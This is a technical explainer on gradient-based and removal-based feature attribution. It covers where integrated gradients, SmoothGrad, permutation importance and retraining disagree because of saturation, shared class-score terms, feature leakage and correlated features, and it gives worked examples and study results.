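Integrated gradients only helps if the path leaves the flat region. With a reference of 0.8 for both features in the worked example, the attributions are 0.012 for a and 0.02 for b, so b ranks first again. Removal with a replacement value of 0.8 gives the same two numbers, so it depends on this choice just as much. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a network in which the whole path lies where a ReLU is inactive, so every attribution is zero. Zero is correct for that reference, because the output is the same at both ends of the path, but the features could still matter against a different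 reference.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) advised choosing a reference with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. Any feature that equals its reference value then gets an attribution of zero. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues note that an attribution multiplied by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is stored as zero.

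One option is to average over many references, as expected gradients does by drawing them from a distribution, usually the training data. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the worked example, the attributions become 0.192 and 0.05, so a still ranks first, but by a factor of about four instead of ten. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this and related methods as ways to make the choice of reference less arbitrary than when a single one is used. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples references along the path and links that sampling to weighting some parts of the path more than others.

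*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit reference as useful because it makes clear what comparison the explanation is making. But the paper warns that an average climate or weather state may never occur, and that even a path between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones, where the model's gradients may be unrealistic.

Because of the path it uses, integrated gradients can also give a score of zero to a feature whose removal changes the output. Let f = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ at 1, x₂ at 3 and both references at 0. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal scores both at 1. Along the straight path from the references to the input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero and integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan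 and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that preferring one of these divisions seems somewhat subjective. But a score of zero for x₂ is misleading if the question is whether the output depends on it.

Shrikumar and colleagues propose a different fix, DeepLIFT, which replaces the slope at each unit with the unit's total change in output divided by its total change in input. One version also gives each feature ½ in this example. *IG2* (2024) makes a similar point about max(x₁, x₂), where the smaller feature gets no credit on the straight path. It replaces both the reference and the path with ones built from the model's gradients.

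Mathematical arguments for the straight path don't show that integrated gradients will rank inputs the way removal does, because they only establish which conditions lead to the method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that the original uniqueness claims have counterexamples, and gives four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

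*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) chooses the integration path using known causal relationships between features. If one gene regulates another and the model uses only the second, the method can still give the first a non-zero attribution. This suits a biologist looking for the origin of an effect, but it means that a non-zero attribution doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

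### Noise from the flat part of the path

Individual features can have large gradients even where the output is flat, because their positive and negative effects can cancel. Integrated gradients still includes these gradients in its attributions. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on 2,500 photographs. They split each path at the point where the score had completed 90% of its rise and computed attributions for each part. On average, the Inception-v3 network reached that point after 28% of the path. The remaining 72% accounted for only a tenth of the change in score, but the overall magnitude of its attributions was about 2.5 times that of the first part.

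Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the first part. They compared rankings by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, then the lowest-ranked pixels first, and measuring the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the ranking agrees better with removal. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with the first part alone, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The order was the same for two other networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes fastest.

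A newer method, from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), divides the change in output at each step among the features. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for features with larger squared gradients. If the output barely changes during a step, no feature's attribution can change much during that step. The attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method.

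The improvement in ranking was much smaller, with an average lead of only 0.44% over the strongest alternative on tests that removed or restored pixels in order of importance. The positive weights also have a drawback, which is that a feature pulling the output down still receives positive credit for any step in which the output rises.

### Why averaging over nearby inputs does not help

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

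(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise).

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input. It is meant for gradients that fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical, and the SmoothGrad paper describes saturation as a separate problem. If the output is constant everywhere the noise reaches, every gradient in the average is zero, so the average is zero too. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to move x down by more than ten standard deviations to reach the region where the gradient is nonzero. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection in 2017 to methods that fit a simple model to nearby samples, since those samples may never leave the flat region.

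In the worked example, the region is only nearly flat, so smoothing helps a little. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range usually worked best for images. If a ranges from 0 to 1, this much noise raises its gradient from 0.034 to between 0.038 and 0.056, which is still below b's gradient of 0.1. The ranking reverses only when the noise reaches about 30%. At that level, many samples are far from the input the analyst wanted to explain, and in a photograph the noise could hide the object.

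## Why can an input with a large gradient be removed without loss?

A feature can have one of the largest gradients in the model, yet replacing it may barely change the output, or may change the output without changing any decisions. A large gradient only guarantees that a very small change in the feature will change the output. The effect of removal also depends on how much the feature usually varies, whether the gradient stays large over that range, and which output the test measures.

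### Steep slopes over short distances

Removing a feature with a large gradient changes the output little if the feature hardly varies, even when all the features share a unit. Suppose a pixel near the edge of an image has a gradient of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while one near the centre has a gradient of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Ranking by gradient puts the edge pixel first, but replacing each pixel with its mean typically changes the output by 0.05 for the edge pixel and 0.3 for the central one.

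Training can even leave a gradient on an input that rarely varies. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the input it multiplies. The corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are almost always black, usually stored as zero, so their weights barely move from their random starting values unless the training method shrinks unused weights. The gradient at those pixels then reflects the random starting weights, and setting the pixels to zero changes nothing when they are already zero.

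Such leftovers explain little of the gradient in a typical image network. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compared the gradients of networks before and after training on four image datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before, and the two were uncorrelated.

Removing a feature that hardly varies is harmless only if the replacement value is close to the feature's usual values. If a medical classifier adds twice the patient's temperature to a score, and most patients are within half a degree of the mean of 37°C, replacing the temperature with the mean changes their scores by at most 1, while replacing it with zero changes them by about 74.

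Ripples, such as the earlier example 0.01 sin(200a), can also give a removable input a large gradient. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input greatly reduces the ripple's contribution, though it does little for saturation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s multiplies the ripple's gradient by exp(−(200s)²/2). The largest gradient falls from 2 to 0.27 with s = 0.01, and to 0.0007 with s = 0.02.

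A slope can also be steep only at rare, extreme values. Take

f = b + 50 × ReLU(a − 0.99),

with a and b independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The output ignores a on 99% of examples and rises steeply with it on the other 1%.

| Measure | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean squared gradient | 25 | 1 |
| Largest gradient | 50 | 1 |
| Variance of the output due to the feature | 0.0008 | 0.083 |

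Input b ranks first by variance, by a factor of about 100. It also ranks first by mean absolute gradient, but input a ranks first by mean squared gradient.

Multiplying the gradient by the displacement worsens the mismatch with removal on those examples. At a = 0.995, with a replacement value of 0.5 (the mean), the product is 50 × 0.495, or about 25. Removing a lowers the output by only 0.25, because the slope is zero for nearly the whole distance between 0.995 and 0.5.

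### Scores that move while the decision stays the same

A feature can have a large and lasting effect on a score without ever changing which class wins. Let

f = z(1 + c),

where the classifier chooses the first class if f is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose that z is 5 on half the examples and −5 on the rest, while c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here z is the evidence for one class or the other, and c acts like the contrast of a photograph, strengthening whatever evidence is present.

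The gradient for c has a size of 5 on every example, while the gradient for z averages 1.5. However, 1 + c is always positive, so c cannot change the sign of f, and shuffling c across examples does not change the accuracy. Shuffling z gives f the wrong sign on about half the examples, so the accuracy of a perfect classifier falls to about 50%.

Scaling the gradients by each feature's standard deviation puts z first, with 7.5 against 1.4 for c. But c's scaled gradient is still well above zero, even though removing c doesn't change the accuracy at all. Removing c also has a sizeable effect if we measure the score instead of the accuracy. For an example with z = 5 and c = 1, setting c to zero halves the score from 10 to 5. The probability of the first class only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, because the classifier was already so confident.

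The mismatch here comes from the choice of output, not the size of the step. Feature c matters for explaining the classifier's confidence but can be ignored when explaining its decisions.

### A term added to every score

The choice of output matters even more when all the class scores contain the same term. Suppose that a classifier computes these scores from two features:

- dog: 3a + 10b
- wolf: a + 10b

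With both features at 1, the scores are 13 and 11, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The gradient of the dog score is 3 for a and 10 for b, so b ranks first by gradient. Setting b to zero lowers both scores by 10, to 3 and 1, so the gap between them is still 2 and the probability is still 88%. Setting a to zero makes the scores equal and lowers the probability to 50%.

The same thing happens with any number of classes and any shared term. Adding g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax fraction by e to the power of g(x), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g.

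Srinivas and Fleuret made this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). The freedom it leaves is complete. Choose any list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each pixel, and let z_c(x) be the score of class c. Now add

g(x) = Σ vᵢxᵢ − z_c(x)

to every score. The new score of class c is simply Σ vᵢxᵢ, so its gradient at pixel i is vᵢ for every input. The numbers could spell out a word or draw a face, and the classifier would still give every photograph the same probabilities as before.

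Such a term can arise without anyone adding it deliberately. Networks usually train on a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so the training examples don't directly constrain the shared part of the scores.

The remedy is to differentiate a quantity from which the shared term cancels. The margin is one such quantity. In the example it equals 2a, so its gradient is 2 for a and 0 for b. The logarithm of the class probability also works. Dividing the earlier formula for the probability's gradient by p_c gives its derivative:

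∂ log p_c/∂xᵢ = Σ pₖ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ),

where the sum again runs over the other classes. Only differences between scores appear, so a shared term cancels. In the example, this derivative is 0.24 for a and 0 for b.

The effect of removal should also be measured on the difference between the class scores. Removing b changes the raw dog score by 10 and removing a changes it by 3, so removal measured on the raw score wrongly ranks b above a, as the gradient does. A classifier with two classes and a single output score doesn't have this problem, because that score is already the difference between the classes.

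### Irrelevant pixels in image networks

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered noise, and researchers have long disagreed about the cause. One possibility is that the scattered pixels matter to the network. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues tested this by making some pixels useless. They replaced the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 by 10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images had about the same test accuracy as usual, but its gradients on the patch were not zero.

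Kim and colleagues also compared the background with the object itself, using 100 correctly classified images. They gradually blanked out the network's internal activity for one region or the other and tracked the margin, which fell much more when they blanked out the object. The network's filters still seemed to pass on background and object features about equally often, although the evidence for this was only visual. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks do not filter out irrelevant features along the way, so a small change to those features can still affect the output.

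Shah and colleagues then tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients were at least more useful than those with the smallest. Their test, DiffROAR, starts by ranking the pixels of every image by gradient. One new network trains on images that keep only the top k% of pixels, with the rest set to zero, and another trains on images that keep only the bottom k%. The result is

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

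A positive value means the ranking puts useful pixels first, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Because the networks are new, the test measures how much information the pixels carry about the class. This is only indirect evidence about the original network.

DiffROAR varied by dataset. It was positive for a simple network that read house numbers from street photographs. On images of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient mostly did no better than ranking them at random. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

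A term shared by all the class scores cannot fully explain this result. It could have affected the original test, in which Shah and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted class's score. But it doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. When they repeated the test with that gradient on both photograph datasets, the result was still negative for k below about 30%.

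Adversarial training alters each image, within a small fixed limit, to increase the loss as much as possible, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. Networks trained this way had positive DiffROAR values on all four datasets, and larger limits gave larger values. With k at 20%, three other network designs scored about −5%, 2% and 1% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, and about 15% after adversarial training.

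### Gradients where the digit could have been

To find the cause, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. The digit is in the top block in half the images and the bottom block in the rest.

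Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the whole uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradients still highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful features appear in other images. A digit could have been in the other block, so the network has to respond to strokes there. To check this, they trained ordinary networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and not the pattern. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

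A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose that an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are zero. A classifier can simply add up the first five numbers:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

If x₂ is 1, the gradient is still 1 for all five features, so they tie. Setting x₂ to zero removes all the evidence, while setting any of the other four to zero changes nothing because they are already zero. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's displacement from zero gives the right answer here, since only x₂ has a nonzero displacement.

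Shah and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with one very wide hidden layer. At least one of the classifiers that keep the examples as far as possible from the decision boundary has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the signal could appear and zero everywhere else. Under certain conditions, ordinary training leads to a classifier that maximises this distance. The proof uses a single output score, so it involves no shared term. In experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem describes.

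They could not prove what adversarial training does, but they conjecture that it leads to a classifier of this form, apart from a constant factor:

f = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)],

with the sum over the same five features. When a feature is zero, both ReLUs are inactive and its gradient is zero. Only the feature that holds the 1 or −1 has a gradient, which matches the result of removal.

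The second classifier is harder to fool than the simple sum. If x₂ is 1 and an attacker lowers all five features by 0.35, the simple sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and its decision flips. The second classifier's output falls from 2 to 0.75, so its decision doesn't change. A flat region around zero protects it but also causes saturation. Changing an empty position from 0 to −1 would cancel the evidence from x₂, even though the gradient at that position is zero.

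The ordinary network's gradient correctly shows that adding a faint stroke to the uninformative block would change the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people use these maps to find which parts of an image led to a prediction, and those people would wrongly conclude that the pattern of lines mattered.

Removal does not always avoid the problem. When Shah and colleagues used occlusion, covering small patches of the BlockMNIST images, the resulting maps also highlighted the uninformative block. This is compatible with blanking the whole block hardly ever changing a prediction, because covering a patch can change a score without changing the prediction. Adversarial training isn't a convenient fix either, because it produces a different classifier, with lower accuracy on unaltered images, and so can't explain one already in use.

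### Ten features of an integer series

Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with removal on named features instead of pixels in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*. They studied three-dimensional spaces built from tree-shaped diagrams with a whole number at each point. A matrix records each diagram, and a formula turns the matrix into an infinite series of integers. They trained networks to predict properties of a space from the first 10,000 integers.

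Two of the six tasks show the disagreement most clearly. In the first, the network had to recognise homology spheres, spaces that share certain algebraic properties with an ordinary sphere. A space is a homology sphere exactly when the determinant of its matrix is 1 or −1. The dataset had 63,603 series, and the network's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 95.2%. In the second task, which used only the 21,180 homology spheres, the network had to determine whether the diagram was shaped like a star or like the letter H. Its accuracy was 96.4%.

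Instead of ranking 10,000 integers, Robinson and colleagues chose ten features that a mathematician would recognise. They trained a second network to predict the classifier's scores from those ten features, then ranked the features by their importance to the second network. These were the top three:

| Task and rank | Gradient saliency | Permutation importance | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
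| Homology sphere or not: 1 | Determinant | Spread of eigenvalues | Smallest eigenvalue |
| 2 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Determinant |
| 3 | **Largest coefficient** | Smallest eigenvalue | Spread of gaps |
| Star or H: 1 | Average gap | Average gap | Average gap |
| 2 | **Largest coefficient** | Spread of gaps | Spread of gaps |
| 3 | Spread of gaps | Leading power | Determinant |

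The eigenvalues describe how the matrix stretches space, and "smallest" and "largest" refer to their absolute values. The gaps are the distances between the non-zero terms of the series. The classifier did not receive the leading power, which is the power at which the series starts.

The largest coefficient ranks in the top three by gradient in both tasks, but not by either of the other measures. Robinson and colleagues report, without giving figures, that it also did not stand out when they removed it or used it alone for prediction. They conclude that the output can be locally sensitive to this feature without depending on it much overall.

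The feature's skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, was about 49, and its kurtosis, which measures the weight of extreme values, was about 3,052. The next most extreme feature, the leading power, had a skewness of about 11 and a kurtosis of about 149. A yes-or-no column has a skewness of 49 when only about one row in 2,400 is "yes".

Robinson and colleagues divided every feature by its standard deviation, so a difference in units cannot explain the ranking. But this correction works poorly for the yes-or-no column, where nearly all the rows have the same value and a "yes" is 49 standard deviations from a "no". The gradient per standard deviation therefore measures sensitivity to a change that almost never occurs in the data.

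To see whether gradients generally favour such features, Robinson and colleagues calculated a bias score for each measure. They computed the rank correlation of the measure's importance values with the features' absolute skewness and with their kurtosis, then averaged the two. A positive score means the measure favours features with extreme values. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between training runs.

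| Task | Gradient saliency | Permutation importance | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homology sphere or not, star diagrams | −0.200 ± 0.416 | −0.315 ± 0.184 | −0.425 ± 0.190 |
| Homology sphere or not, H diagrams | −0.481 ± 0.100 | −0.456 ± 0.137 | −0.577 ± 0.117 |
| Homology sphere or not, both | −0.194 ± 0.157 | −0.505 ± 0.142 | −0.709 ± 0.115 |
| Star or H, homology spheres | 0.304 ± 0.200 | 0.201 ± 0.122 | −0.017 ± 0.176 |
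| Star or H, other spaces | −0.391 ± 0.253 | −0.769 ± 0.111 | −0.761 ± 0.058 |
| Star or H, both | −0.362 ± 0.064 | −0.666 ± 0.174 | −0.769 ± 0.028 |

Most of the scores are negative, so all three measures usually favoured features with well-behaved distributions. The exception is the star-or-H task on homology spheres, where the scores for gradients and permutation importance are positive and the score for Shapley values is close to zero. Gradients had the highest score in five of the six tasks, but the difference is sometimes small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence supports the relative claim that gradients avoid extreme features less than the other measures do. Robinson and colleagues warn against a stronger claim, since gradients also ranked ordinary features such as the average gap highly.

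A more basic limitation is that the rankings describe the second network, not the classifier. On new examples, the second network explained 57% of the variation in the classifier's scores in the first task and 73% in the second. For homology spheres with star diagrams, it explained only 19%, and the result varied widely between runs, so the rankings for that task mean little. According to the paper's appendix, the gradient measure multiplies each hidden unit's gradient by the unit's activity, which could give extra weight to examples with extreme values.

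Other experiments in the paper suggest that the fit matters. When Robinson and colleagues gave the classifier only the non-zero integers and their positions, the second network explained between 85% and 99% of the variation. The largest coefficient then dropped out of the top three by gradient in all six tasks. But in two tasks, gradients ranked the leading power first, while neither of the other measures had it in the top three.

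Robinson and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the ten features, which removed the need for a second network. All three measures ranked the same feature first in all six tasks, compared with two of the six in the original experiment. In the star-or-H task on homology spheres, the largest coefficient now ranked third by permutation importance and outside the top three by gradient, the reverse of the original pattern.

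## Why can removal miss inputs that the model uses?

When inputs are redundant, removing one may barely change the output because another carries the same information. Redundancy can also make the gradient for an input small, so the two rankings may agree and both be misleading. It can also make two removal tests disagree, one that shuffles a feature in a fixed model and one that trains a new model without it.

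### When either input is enough

Take

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

with a and b both at 0.9 and a replacement value of 0. The output is close to 1 if either feature is close to 1. Here it is 0.99.

The gradient for a is 1 − b, or 0.1, and the gradient for b is also 0.1. Setting either a or b alone to zero lowers f from 0.99 to 0.9, a loss of 0.09. Setting both to zero lowers f to 0, a loss of 0.99, although the two single losses add up to only 0.18.

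Gradient and removal agree exactly here, since the gradient of 0.1 times the displacement of 0.9 equals the removal effect of 0.09. If we add a third term, 0.2c, with c at 1, then c has a gradient and a removal effect of 0.2. It ranks first by both measures, although a and b together supply 0.99 of the total output of 1.19.

If a and b are both at 1, their gradients are zero and removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with the same behaviour to argue that removal tests, like gradients, can underestimate the importance of inputs whose effect has levelled off. Removing an input reveals saturation only if the remaining inputs don't keep the output at the same level.

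The Shapley value avoids this by also counting what each feature adds when the other is absent. If a is added first, it raises the output by 0.9, and b then adds 0.09. If b is added first, the amounts swap. Averaging the two orders gives each feature (0.9 + 0.09)/2 = 0.495, so both now rank above c. Integrated gradients gives the same answer here, because a's gradient averages 0.55 along the path and 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495.

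Splitting the credit can still rank c first when many features share it. With six interchangeable features instead of two, all at 1, each would get a sixth of the total, or 0.167, which is less than c's 0.2.

### Fixed models and retrained models

In that example the redundancy is in the model's formula, and a and b could be unrelated across the dataset. Redundancy can also be in the data. Suppose that the target is a + 0.3c and that b is an exact copy of a. All three features have a variance of 1, and c is independent of the others. One model that predicts the target perfectly is

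f = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.3c.

Shuffling raises the mean squared error by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 for a and 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 for c, according to Hooker and Mentch's formula for linear models, so it ranks a above c, as the gradients do.

Retraining reverses the order. A new model without a can still predict perfectly by using b + 0.3c, so removing a adds no error. A new model without c can at best predict a, which leaves an error of 0.09.

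| Feature | Gradient | Error after shuffling in the fixed model | Error after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| a and b together | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The last row shuffles a and b as a pair, so that they stay equal. Shuffling them separately gives 1.5.)

Shuffling measures how much this model uses a feature, while retraining measures how much of the feature's information the other data can replace. If a and b are readings from two sensors, a hospital needs the shuffling result to know what happens if one sensor fails tomorrow. It needs the retraining result to decide whether to stop buying that sensor, if it is willing to retrain the model.

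*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values. For a loan applicant who wants to know why the model made its prediction, a version that changes features without regard to their correlations was better at finding changes that would move the prediction. For a biologist who wants to find relationships in the data, a version that respects the correlations recovered more of the truly relevant features from a sparse linear model, which ignores many of its inputs.

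### How importance shrinks as correlation rises

The ranking can reverse even when two features are not exact copies and their correlation is well below 1. Suppose the target and the model are both 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.3c, where the features are normally distributed and a and b have correlation ρ. Because b can predict a share ρ² of a's variance, retraining without a leaves an error of 0.25(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation of a and b | Shuffling a | Retraining without a | Retraining without c |
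|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |

The two features tie at a correlation of 0.8, and above that c ranks first.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives formulas for any number of features. Each feature combines its own independent signal with a fraction Δ of every other feature's signal, and importance is measured as the square root of the rise in error. For a feature with slope β, retrained importance is roughly β(1 − Δ), while permutation importance depends only on the slope and the feature's variance. With 12 features and Δ at 0.5, any two features have a correlation of 0.93, and retrained importance is about 52% of what it would be with independent features.

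Simulated linear regressions matched these formulas closely. Random forests followed the same trends with larger deviations, but Bladen and colleagues tested them only on data with linear relationships.

Permutation importance can rank correlated features too high. When Hooker and Mentch trained forests and neural networks on simulated data, shuffling ranked two features with a correlation of 0.9 above independent features with the same true slope. They attribute this to the unrealistic combinations of values that shuffling creates. Bladen and colleagues point instead to how forests grow. Each split uses one feature, and correlated features are strong candidates for early splits because each also carries the others' effect.

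One response is conditional permutation, which draws the replacement from values plausible given the other features. But this changes what the test measures. In the example with exact copies, a must equal b, so the replacement always equals the original and a scores zero.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this holds generally for squared error. If the model predicts the true average label, half the rise in error from conditional permutation equals the rise from retraining without the feature. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) likewise warns that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features. An analyst who adopts conditional permutation only to get realistic inputs therefore also switches from a question about the model to one about the data.

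A feature can score zero even if no other column is an exact copy of it. Suppose one column holds u, another holds u², and the target is u². Retraining without the u² column doesn't increase the error, because a flexible model can square u. Retraining without u doesn't increase it either, because the u² column equals the target. Both columns score zero, although together they determine the target completely.

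Du and colleagues accept these zeros for selecting features, but not for describing which measurements carry the signal. Their method first converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and passes the scores back to the original features. In the example with copies, it would give a and b the full score of 1 each. They warn that a large score does not mean the feature is indispensable.

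### Why retraining can reorder correlated features

The equal split between a and b was only one possibility. Any model of the form

f = wa + (1 − w)b + 0.3c

predicts the target perfectly. With w at 0.1, the gradients are 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b. With w at 0.9, they swap. Accuracy cannot decide between these models, so the order of a and b may depend on random details of training.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They define three properties of a ranking:

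- faithful: if a model's importance score is higher for one feature than for another, the ranking puts that feature higher;
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce;
- complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must place one of the two features, say a, above the other, b, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But that order is unfaithful to a model that scores b higher. The proof also passes the Lean proof checker.

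The result covers gradients as well as removal because it makes no assumption about how the scores are computed. But the proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption that equally good models will disagree. Correlation is only a reason to expect that disagreement. The definition of stability is also demanding, since it rules out any ranking that changes with the model. Someone explaining one deployed classifier doesn't need this stability, because a model that relies on different features should have a different ranking.

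Stability matters more when people treat the ranking as a fact about the world. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast tumour dataset with 30 features, using gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. When features were ranked by Shapley values, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models.

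Permutation importance was even less stable. It ordered 91% of feature pairs unreliably, meaning that the order reversed more than 10% of the time, compared with 41% for Shapley values. Some of this instability comes from the experiment's design, because each model had its own test set. In a separate run with Shapley values, using the same test set for every model lowered the share of unreliable pairs from 37% to 23%.

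Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unreliable correlated pair in 68% of them. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Datasets with more features have many more pairs, and a dataset counts if even one pair is unreliable, so these figures don't mean that most of a typical ranking is arbitrary.

Correlated features cause this problem only if they are also similarly important. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed reliable because age contributed about three times as much.

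*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines one cause. If an early tree happens to split on a, later trees fit the remaining errors, which b can do little to reduce, so importance concentrates on the feature used first. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised model, that feature's importance is greater by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. They measured much smaller factors, between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on tree depth.

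Their remedy is to average the scores over many separately trained models and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. This gives up completeness. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. The two measures of tumour size were harder to separate and still swapped places 30% of the time. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not match the model in use.

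### Removing groups of features

The more direct remedy is to remove redundant features together. For a group G, the effect is

Δ_G(x) = f(x) − f(x with every feature in G replaced).

This gives 0.99 for the pair in the opening example. With the exact copies, the pair scores far above c whether or not the model is retrained.

It is hard to know which groups of features to test. A model with d features has 2^d − 1 possible groups, which is 1,023 for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. Testing only pairs takes much less computation, since 30 features form 435 pairs.

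*iLOCO* (2025) proposes a score for pairs of inputs. It adds the losses from removing each input alone and retraining, then subtracts the loss from removing both and retraining. A strongly negative score marks an important redundant pair, such as the copies a and b, which score 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The pair a and c scores 0 + 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. However, if the data held three copies of a, removing any two would leave the third, and every pair would score zero.

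Analysts therefore usually choose the groups in advance. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) lists three sources for them: knowledge of the subject, such as related medical codes; correlations or clusters in the data; and the structure of the model, such as image patches. Caraker and colleagues group features whose absolute correlation is above 0.5. They recommend reporting each group's total and describing its members as interchangeable.

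Correlation is a convenient way to look for redundant inputs, but it misses some redundancy. If u is spread symmetrically around zero, u and u² have zero correlation, even though u determines u². Correlation also cannot detect redundancy that exists only in the model's formula, as in the opening example. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for suspected duplicates, such as one temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Merging the two columns should leave the explanation essentially unchanged, and the paper reports that gradient-based and Shapley explanations often fail such tests.

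Removing features as a group can also hide inputs that removing them one at a time would reveal. If f = a − b and the two features are nearly equal, each has a gradient of size 1 and a large effect when shuffled alone, but replacing both with zero barely changes f. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) finds this pattern in models that add up one curve per feature. When two features carried conflicting signals, the pair's importance fell to zero as their correlation approached 1. Reporting single and group effects side by side is therefore worthwhile.

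### Group removal in a working system

*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses group removal to decide which features to drop from its recommendation models. The company first shuffles features one at a time in the fixed model, then shuffles the weakest ones together in nested sets, each containing the previous one. This avoids searching every possible group. Only the sets that pass go on to retraining and then to a trial with live users.

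Arun and colleagues started with 189 small groups of features that had each seemed safe to remove. They shuffled the groups cumulatively, starting with the least important, and measured how well the model ranked items that users opened above items they did not. Shuffling another group changed the score 176 times, and 68 of those changes made it worse. The individual results added up to a predicted improvement of 6.6%, but shuffling all the groups improved the score by 3.1%.

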